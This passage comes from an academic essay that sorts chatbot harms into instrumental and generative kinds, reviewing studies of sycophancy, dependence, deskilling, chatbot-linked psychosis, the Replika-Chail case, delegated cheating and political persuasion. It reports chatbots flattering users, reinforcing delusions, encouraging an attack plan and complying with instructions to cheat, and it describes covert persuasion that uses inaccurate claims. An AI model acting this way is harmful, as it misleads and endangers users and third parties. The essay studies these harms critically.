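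Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants who got approval were less willing to apologize or otherwise mend things, by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined quarrels and by 10 per cent in the real ones, where the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also more certain that they had been right. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. The approving replies mentioned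 the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot establish whether flattery or criticism changed people's responses. Suppose people would rate their willingness to apologize at 4.5 without talking to anyone. If criticism raises the rating to 5 and flattery has no effect, the gap between the two groups is half a point. If people instead start at 5, flattery lowers the rating to 4.5, and criticism has no effect, the gap is the same, but flattery does harm only in the second case.

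In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person significantly more than those who had used the neutral one, and they considered the other side about as much. This is the best reason to doubt the harm, but it isn't decisive, because someone can blame the other person less and still be unwilling to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had also noticed that people often read a neutral reply as agreement, so the neutral chatbot may have flattered people a little too. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a second AI step to remove approving language from its replies.

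The same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a chatbot about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the flattering chatbot reported being less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. They may have been comparing other people with the chatbot, which they felt understood them almost as well as the people they knew did. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

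Users also felt better after flattering conversations and found them more helpful. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they found it understanding and easy to talk to.

A man who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend and comes away too sure of himself has suffered interface harm, as a by-product of asking for advice. He is less willing to apologize, which may hurt his friend more than it hurts him. The harm is not zemiosis, because he has not acquired a harmful aim. Whether the chatbot was working as designed depends on how much it flattered him. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so the company clearly did not want that much flattery. But milder flattery brings users back, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little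 incentive to train it away.

### Dependence and loneliness

Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot feels a need for it and is distressed without it. A chatbot is always available, so a lonely person may turn to it instead of calling a friend, see fewer people, and become lonelier. But having something to talk to may also make a lonely person feel better, and studies of companion chatbots have found evidence of both effects.

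*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss a personal topic, an impersonal topic or anything they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

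Participants who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened afterwards. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week would probably have been lonelier by the fourth and talked to the chatbot more. The average participant also talked for only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial included few heavy users.

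The randomly assigned conditions are better evidence, and their results were partly reassuring. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the AI, those who used the expressive voice were less dependent at the end than those who used text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of the same length, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday. The researchers varied how much the model behaved like someone looking for a friend. They did this by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, in measured amounts. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, while the friendliest version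 put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was not far below the level of friendliness with the greatest effect.

People at first rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people who talked to the friendly versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Psychologists who study addiction describe a similar pattern, in which someone keeps wanting a thing while liking it less.

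None of this measurably affected health. After four weeks, emotional health was the same whether people had talked to friendly or unfriendly versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Loneliness and contact with others did not differ significantly either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial with 183 people that also found no overall effect on loneliness. In the British trial, people who discussed their feelings ended up slightly worse off than people who discussed politics. A comparison with volunteers who had talked to the model only once suggests that the political conversations had done some good and the emotional ones had done nothing, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

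Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking of the model had gone up or down. They found that 23 per cent wanted the model more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. But about a quarter of participants would have fallen into that group if both ratings had drifted at random. The difference between versions is more informative, and implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who get a friendly version instead of a cold one.

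*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 trial that blocked access to AI assistants, for either two weeks or one day, for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group met more people in person. A change of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The groups still differed two weeks after the ban ended.

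Surprisingly, about 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Some said that during the ban they had asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas instead of asking the chatbot. Small exchanges like these keep people in touch, and a useful assistant removes the reason for them. People also did about as much work without AI as with it.

There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who kept to the two-week ban earned 80 dollars, compared with under 6 dollars for the one-day ban. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this, but no adjustment can show how the people who left felt. The ban had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Heavy daily users also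 benefited no more than light ones, which is odd if chatbot use causes loneliness in proportion to the time spent on it. People with older accounts did benefit more.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. For about a year, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. It linked continued companionship with lower wellbeing, but only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and the study did not assign them to keep or give up a companion.

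The extra loneliness in the American trial, if it is real, is interface harm, because people who asked an AI for something like a recipe missed the phone call they would otherwise have made. The wish for an AI companion is different because people acquired it by talking to one. It would be zemiosis if it harmed them, but the British trial found no such harm on average, so for most people it is so far only a new want. Makers of companion apps sell companionship, and some attachment is part of the product. OpenAI, by contrast, treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a fault to reduce. It estimates that 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

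### Loss of skill

People learn to solve equations by struggling with them, and a chatbot can remove the struggle. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning in a randomized experiment in Turkish high schools. Human-AI Coevolution's *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* reports that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17 per cent worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that the researchers had set up as a tutor almost eliminated the loss. *Learning Impacts*, citing the OECD, gives the same 17 per cent fall, after practice scores that were 48 per cent higher than without AI. Those higher scores would have given students good reason to think they were learning.

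The experiment took place in one country and one subject, with an older model, but its finding agrees with data from an American mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of the platform's data to compare word problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that depended on a graph, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems. On supervised tests, where cheating was harder, they also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems. This was not a randomized trial, and something other than AI could have affected word problems in particular. But a more general explanation, such as school closures or a decline in effort, would also have to explain why students' results on graph problems did not fall as much.

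While these students failed to gain a skill, doctors may lose one they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines this risk in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully without them.

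Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The Decoder reports that 19 experienced doctors did the 1,443 procedures. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the margin of error runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5, so the drop is unlikely to be chance but could be quite small. The bigger problem is that other changes in the same months, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could also have contributed to the drop. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

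In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI in education for Stanford University. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could test cause and effect well. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) had found 20 such papers. Students who had AI produce work for them often did worse later without it. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, Canadian beginner programmers had AI write complete programs and could not properly explain them.

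Results were better, but still mixed, when students used AI to explain new material or guide their practice. Two of the newer studies found that American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to study an unfamiliar topic did better on tests taken without AI. Walker and colleagues suggest that these results differ from the Turkish experiment's because students used the chatbots differently, but nobody has shown this by assigning students to one use or the other with the same tool. Students tended to enjoy studying with AI even when they learned no more from it. None of the 52 studies shows whether gains or losses last for years.

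Loss of skill is the clearest interface harm of the four effects. Like the typist with the painful wrists, the student and the doctor were using a tool for its purpose, and neither acquired a harmful aim. Losing a skill is a harm only if the person still needs it, and few people are worse off because they can no longer find a square root by hand. But a student needs algebra for the next course, and a doctor needs to be able to spot growths herself when the system is down, because missing one would harm her patient.

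In each case the product also worked as designed. The chatbot gave answers to someone who asked for them, and the colonoscopy system marked growths. The tutoring version in the Turkish experiment suggests that a different design can avoid much of the damage, at least when students cannot switch to the ordinary chatbot.

### Delusions and suicidal crises

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users (700 per million) had conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent (The Star, 2025). The figures do not measure how many of these users were in trouble because of ChatGPT, and the conversations may have helped some users.

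*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way that chatbots could contribute to delusions. A user who is already vulnerable talks intensively with a chatbot, which tends to agree with him and sometimes makes things up. Suppose he suspects that his neighbours are signalling to him with their lights. A friend would probably look doubtful and change the subject, but a sycophantic chatbot may accept the suspicion and add to it by suggesting a code that the lights could be using.

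In the largest hospital study of such cases, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the matches themselves. They judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 patients.

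In 18 of these 28 cases, the chatbot had reinforced symptoms that were already there. In 6, it had become the subject of the delusion. Only 3 patients were previously healthy people whose symptoms began with the chatbot, and 1 patient fitted no category. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. Even so, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, so few were new to mental illness.

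The true number could be higher, because doctors can only record chatbot use that they hear about. Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013 per cent is hardly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, although they say it "converges" with that figure. Their rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week, whatever the cause of their symptoms.

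It is very hard to tell whether chatbots make people ill or whether people who are becoming ill use chatbots more. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available at any hour. We would therefore expect some patients to have long, strange chat logs even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. She also had a fever, a racing heart, a week of total insomnia and spells of confusion, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

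A chatbot can contribute to harm even when a patient's illness has another cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted his medical advice. The drug explains why he fell ill, but a patient who is told that his doctors are wrong may stay ill for longer.

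Of the 28 American cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a record of sycophancy. But by then far more people were using chatbots, and more doctors knew to ask about them. On this evidence, chatbots probably make some psychotic episodes worse, but it is much less certain that they often start one in a healthy person.

These cases are hard to fit into Wood's categories. When a chatbot reinforces a delusion, the damage is a by-product of use, as in interface harm, but a delusion can also produce new aims. If the man with mania decided to refuse treatment because of what the chatbot had told him, that decision would be zemiosis. The 6 patients with delusions about AI may belong in neither category, since without chatbots they might have had the same illness with delusions about television instead. Someone who intended to die before opening the app did not get that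 aim from the chatbot, though its replies may strengthen or weaken the aim.

AI makers have tried hardest to remove harm to users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company says cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 92 per cent on tests about psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent on tests about suicide.

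These are large improvements on deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, and that error rates on them do not represent ordinary conversations. An 80 per cent fall in bad answers on a test therefore need not mean 80 per cent fewer people in hospital. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also says that the company was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, like those the girl in London had been having with her chatbot.

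### Averages and rare cases

The trials of dependence found average effects close to zero, which is consistent with the severe hospital cases. If 700 users in a million lost 3 points on a ten-point scale of wellbeing and the others were unaffected, the average would fall by 0.002 points, which no trial could detect. At OpenAI's weekly rate, a trial with 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, and the British trial with 2,028 people would include one or two.

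Chatbot use is also very uneven. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Using a chatbot for five minutes a day on a set topic does not closely reproduce how those users behave.

A small average can also hide less extreme differences between users. The fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness could mean that everybody became very slightly less lonely without AI, in which case the effect matters mainly because so many people use chatbots. It could equally mean that one person in ten improved by a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed. A minority of users would then gain a great deal from giving up chatbots, and it would be worth finding out who they are.

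Researchers can look for such a minority by reporting how many people got much better or much worse, as Kirk and colleagues tried to do. This works for an effect on one person in ten or one in 23. For an effect on seven people in ten thousand, researchers would need a trial of about 14,000 people to expect ten cases in a given week. They would probably have to remove those ten people from the trial as soon as they noticed the effect.

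## What if an AI system changes its user and serves that user at once?

Harm that starts with very few chatbot users can still reach people who have never used the app. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer encountered Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the Replika app. A chatbot could contribute to an attack like this by changing what its user wants, by helping him get it, or both.

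### An old plan and a new companion

The dates suggest that Replika did not give Chail his aim. Hilliard (2023), the judge who sentenced him to nine years, set them out in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

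Three days later he told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked if it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

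On Hilliard's findings, the answer to both test questions is yes, because Chail had the aim before he used Replika and the attack was his own act. The judge concluded that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became psychotic, which happened no earlier than September 2021. Some of the evidence came from Chail himself, who may have rewritten his journal to fit a story, but the date he bought the crossbow does not depend on his account. His aim to kill was therefore not zemiosis caused by Replika.

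Chail also gained a new reason to pursue his existing aim. He told one psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. He could hardly have wanted that before December, although he came to believe that Sarai was a female voice he had heard since childhood. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic. The prosecution's expert thought he was not, but still believed the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

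None of Wood's six kinds of generative harm quite covers this. Even harm translation does not fit, because Chail had already chosen his target and his weapon. But strengthening someone's aim is still a generative contribution if they would otherwise have given it up. Nobody can establish that Chail would have given up his plan, which he had kept to for months without Sarai.

Chail's conversations with the chatbot gave him a reason to go to Windsor, but they also helped to stop him. On 11 December the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live. He said in a police interview that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realized he was not a killer and walked up to the officer to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that he had abandoned the plan for this reason.

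The chatbot gave Chail very little practical help. It approved a change of date and, according to his journal, told him his target was at a castle. His tools were a crossbow and a rope ladder. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a user's aim, but only a weak example of one that then helps carry it out. A present-day agent that can search the web and place orders could do much more of both.

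*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels to explain how a program could affect a user like Chail, who had set it up himself a few days earlier. A reader can weep for a character without believing the character exists, because reading fiction is a game of make-believe. The text of a novel is fixed, but a chatbot responds to its user, so the two produce the story together. In their story, Chail was an assassin and the chatbot played someone who loved him.

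This explanation fits people who know what they are talking to. Chail sometimes did, and on 18 December he tested the chatbot by asking whether it loved him only because of its programming. But Hilliard found that he did not accept the results of such tests. By Christmas Chail was no longer playing a game, since he had, Hilliard found, a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel.

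### Who started it?

Chail brought his plan to the conversation, but sometimes the chatbot introduces something harmful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 cases, or 29.3 per cent. Their six categories include harassment, verbal abuse and self-harm.

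They also gave the chatbot one of four roles, depending on whether it had started the harmful behaviour and how directly it took part. A chatbot that insults its user is a perpetrator. One that suggests he should stop eating is an instigator, because it starts something that he has to carry out. If the user already wants to frighten a former partner, a chatbot that helps him write the messages is a facilitator, and one that merely tells him she deserves it is an enabler. Chail's chatbot was mostly an enabler. (Calling a chatbot a perpetrator in this sense does not settle whether it is an actor, since the role depends on its behaviour and not on whether it has aims.)

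These roles help describe how the two kinds of harm combine. A chatbot might begin as an instigator, a generative role, by suggesting to a lonely man that his colleagues are laughing at him. A week later, when he asks for help getting back at them, it might become a facilitator, which is an instrumental role. Investigators who saw only the second conversation would think he had the aim before he ever talked to the chatbot.

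The Replika data have the same weakness. An excerpt usually contains only a few exchanges, so it can show who raised a subject that day but not where the user's wish came from. Users also chose which screenshots to post, probably striking ones, so the 29.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often Replika behaved badly. The study classified what the chatbot wrote and did not follow users to find out whether they came to harm.

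### Asking a machine to cheat

Companion chatbots influence people through what they write, but a machine can also do so through the way it takes instructions, even if it never writes back. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In the basic task, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

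In the first study, 597 Americans did this in one of four ways. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Another group chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, somewhat dishonest or all sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

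| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example reports | About 50% |
| They set the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's dislike of seeing themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The drop in honesty among people who wrote rules surprised the researchers, because those participants had no such excuse.

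The figure for the dial looks worse than it is because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. People who turned the dial at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the result. To guard against this problem, the researchers also compared the total points each group's choices produced, and their main findings held. They held again when a second group of 801 people could choose whether to delegate, though only about half delegated. The order of the four methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

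Later experiments tested whether agents obey. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. By their own account, they requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not request significantly more from the AI model than from the human. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent. About half of the human agents refused, although they lost money by refusing.

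The researchers then replaced the die-rolling task with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, the machine agents complied in 61 per cent of their responses, compared with 26 per cent for humans. In both groups, about 35 per cent of responses declared everything. The difference came from people who did not want to refuse outright and declared part of their income, which the machines rarely did.

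A warning could reduce the models' compliance, but an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked much better than a general reminder about fairness. Warnings worked best on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

The experiments separate the two contributions unusually well. The way people gave instructions affected how many of them asked for cheating, and the choice of agent affected how much of the requested cheating was carried out. The dial's effect is generative, because it made people willing to ask for cheating they would not have done themselves, and the machine's obedience is instrumental. But the change in the person is modest. Everybody would have liked the extra 25 cents from the start, and the experiments do not show that anyone who turned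 the dial became less honest afterwards.

### The campaigner and the voter

In the cheating experiments, the person who used the machine was also the person affected by it, but in political persuasion these are usually different people. Suppose an association of landlords pays for a chatbot that uses false figures to talk tenants out of supporting a limit on rents. The tenants vote against the limit, the limit fails, and their rents go up. For the association, the harm is instrumental because it used the chatbot to achieve an aim it already had. For a tenant, the harm is generative because he voted against his own interest after the chatbot had changed what he wanted.

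Chatbots can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

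A typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the AI's claims became less accurate as it made more of them. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, and they do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive, since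 ordering one model to make things up did not have that effect.

AI models may already be better at persuasion than people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) left human persuaders out of the 6,157-participant experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* because an earlier generation of models had already outperformed human persuaders.

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily harm them or lead them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The petitions were for causes such as protecting trees and ending a limit on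 child benefits, so few of the signatures can have harmed anyone, but the landlords could use the same methods.

In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mainly among people who had. It got those supporters to act on an aim they already held, much as Sarai's approval may have done for Chail. The researchers found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it increased signing. But one of their two comparisons covered only eight methods, all of which increased signing by similar amounts, so they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

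All these people were paid to sit and talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion outside that setting. They built their own chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters used it for everyday purposes for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, another group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

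Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100. The subject came up in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people with the altered chatbot never encountered it. Rarity explains only part of the difference, since even among people who did encounter the argument, passing remarks had an estimated effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, much less than the nine-minute open conversation.

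This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it suggests that the threat is much smaller than the earlier experiments made it seem. But the researchers tested only one subject, used a deliberately restrained instruction, and had not trained the model to persuade. A company with a hundred million users might also be satisfied with changing one vote in a hundred. It would run some risk of losing customers, since people who used the altered chatbot found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

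### When better means meet more aims

The arithmetic of guns and violent quarrels also applies to an AI system that affects both people's aims and their means. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of a service's 1,000 users want to harm someone and 20 per cent of them succeed, causing 2 harms. An improved system might raise the success rate to 50 per cent. It might also encourage more users to want to harm someone, increasing their number from 10 to 25.

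| | 20% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 users have a harmful aim | 2 harms | 5 harms |
| 25 users have a harmful aim | 5 harms | 12.5 harms on average |

Either change alone adds 3 harms, but both together add 10.5, which is 4.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The additional 4.5 occur because the 15 new people also have a chance of success that is 30 percentage points higher. Like the 2 deaths in the gun example, these harms require both changes.

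In general, if having better means multiplies the original number of harms, *H*, by *a*, and having additional aims multiplies it by *b*, then the harms that require both changes number *H*(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1). Here that is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5. When both changes are small, adding their separate effects gives nearly the right total. If each change alone added 10 per cent, the two together would add 21 per cent instead of 20. When the effects are large, adding the results of separate studies of what AI does for criminals and what it does to users can therefore underestimate the total, even if both studies are accurate.

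The example assumes that the 15 new people benefit from the better means as much as the original 10, but someone who picked up an idea from a chatbot last week may be less determined than someone who has been planning for a year, and so benefit less. If the new people still succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, there would be 8 harms, and the two changes together would add 6, the sum of what each adds alone. Whether the combination does more harm than that sum depends on how much help the newly tempted people accept.

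### Counting harms or contributions

We could use the distinction between instrumental and generative harm to sort whole events, causal contributions or the questions an investigator asks. Sorting whole events works badly here. In the invented example, a user deliberately caused each of the 12.5 harms with the system's help, so a strict classification would label them all instrumental and the record would omit the 15 additional aims. The tenants' loss would have to go into both classes, or into whichever one the person classifying it preferred.

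Sorting contributions works better. If contributions can reduce harm as well as increase it, this approach can account for a chatbot that encourages a man on 22 December and helps to stop him three days later. It also fits the cheating experiments, where the dial and the machine that followed instructions contributed at different stages.

In the tenants' case, the persuasive chatbot serves the landlords by affecting the tenants, so it makes a single contribution that is instrumental in relation to the landlords and generative in relation to the tenants. A gun's two contributions to a shooting are separate, since we can imagine a gun that makes killing easier without making anyone want to kill. Counting the chatbot's contribution once under each heading would count the same harm twice, so a description of a contribution should say whose means it was and whom it changed.

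An investigator would get useful answers in all these cases by asking what people did with the technology and what it did to them. But the answers would be the same for a gun that changed its owner and a chatbot that changed a stranger on its owner's behalf, so the investigator would also need to work out how the human and technological contributions were related.

### Is the distinction too general for digital systems?

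Elias extends her complaint about "technology" as an umbrella term to Wood's framework. She argues that if the framework applies equally well to firearms, speed bumps and software, it will miss the specific conditions that digital systems create. She identifies four. First, the software matters more than the device, as when a phone is used mainly to reach a music service. Second, people use the device and its programs together, and can switch between programs in a moment. Third, digital systems collect data even about people who are not using them. Fourth, they have an agency of their own, which is directed towards collecting data and produces effects that nobody planned.

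Some of these points improve the analysis of the cases above. The encouragement Chail received came from one program on his phone, so attributing it to the phone would be too broad. Speed also matters, because a person can confide in a system and then immediately give it orders. Chail needed a chatbot for encouragement and a crossbow for the attack, but a more capable system might provide both the encouragement and the means.

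The claim about agency is less convincing. A company that wants data has an aim, and its software may serve that aim very well without having one of its own. Elias is right that the software can have effects the company didn't intend, but that doesn't show it has agency, since lead paint had unintended effects too.

She is also especially concerned with influence that users do not notice. Velez and colleagues tested one form of it and found a small effect, and their participants noticed more than one might expect. Their result suggests that an influence is not powerful simply because it is digital and hard to see. It does not rule out stronger hidden influence from a social media feed, which selects everything its users see, whether or not they have raised the subject.

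Elias's four conditions are too general for AI, since a music service meets all of them. Unlike a music service, a chatbot answers what the user has just said, as Chail's did when he asked about changing the date. Its maker can also alter what it says to everyone by changing a few lines of instructions, whereas a gun manufacturer cannot change the guns it has already sold. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

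A general distinction can still be useful when the details differ. Fire investigators distinguish arson from accident whether the fuel was straw or petrol, though they also need to know how each burns. Similarly, researchers can use the distinction between instrumental and generative harm to look for both what a user did with a chatbot and what the chatbot did to the user, though they need to understand chatbots to find these contributions. The objection would be much more serious if digital systems made the two impossible to separate.

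An AI system comes close to changing and serving its user at once when a single property affects both. A sycophantic chatbot may approve of a bad idea and then help to carry it out. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the newer models in their experiments may have resisted warnings against cheating because their makers had trained them harder to please users. In the invented example, making such a system more agreeable could raise both the number of harmful aims, from 10 to 25, and the success rate, from 20 to 50 per cent. The boxes with 5 harms, where only one of these figures rises, would then describe systems that no company had released. Researchers could still build them, for instance by training one version to flatter its users but refuse harmful requests, and another to comply without encouraging them.

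## Does the distinction help decide who is responsible and what to change?

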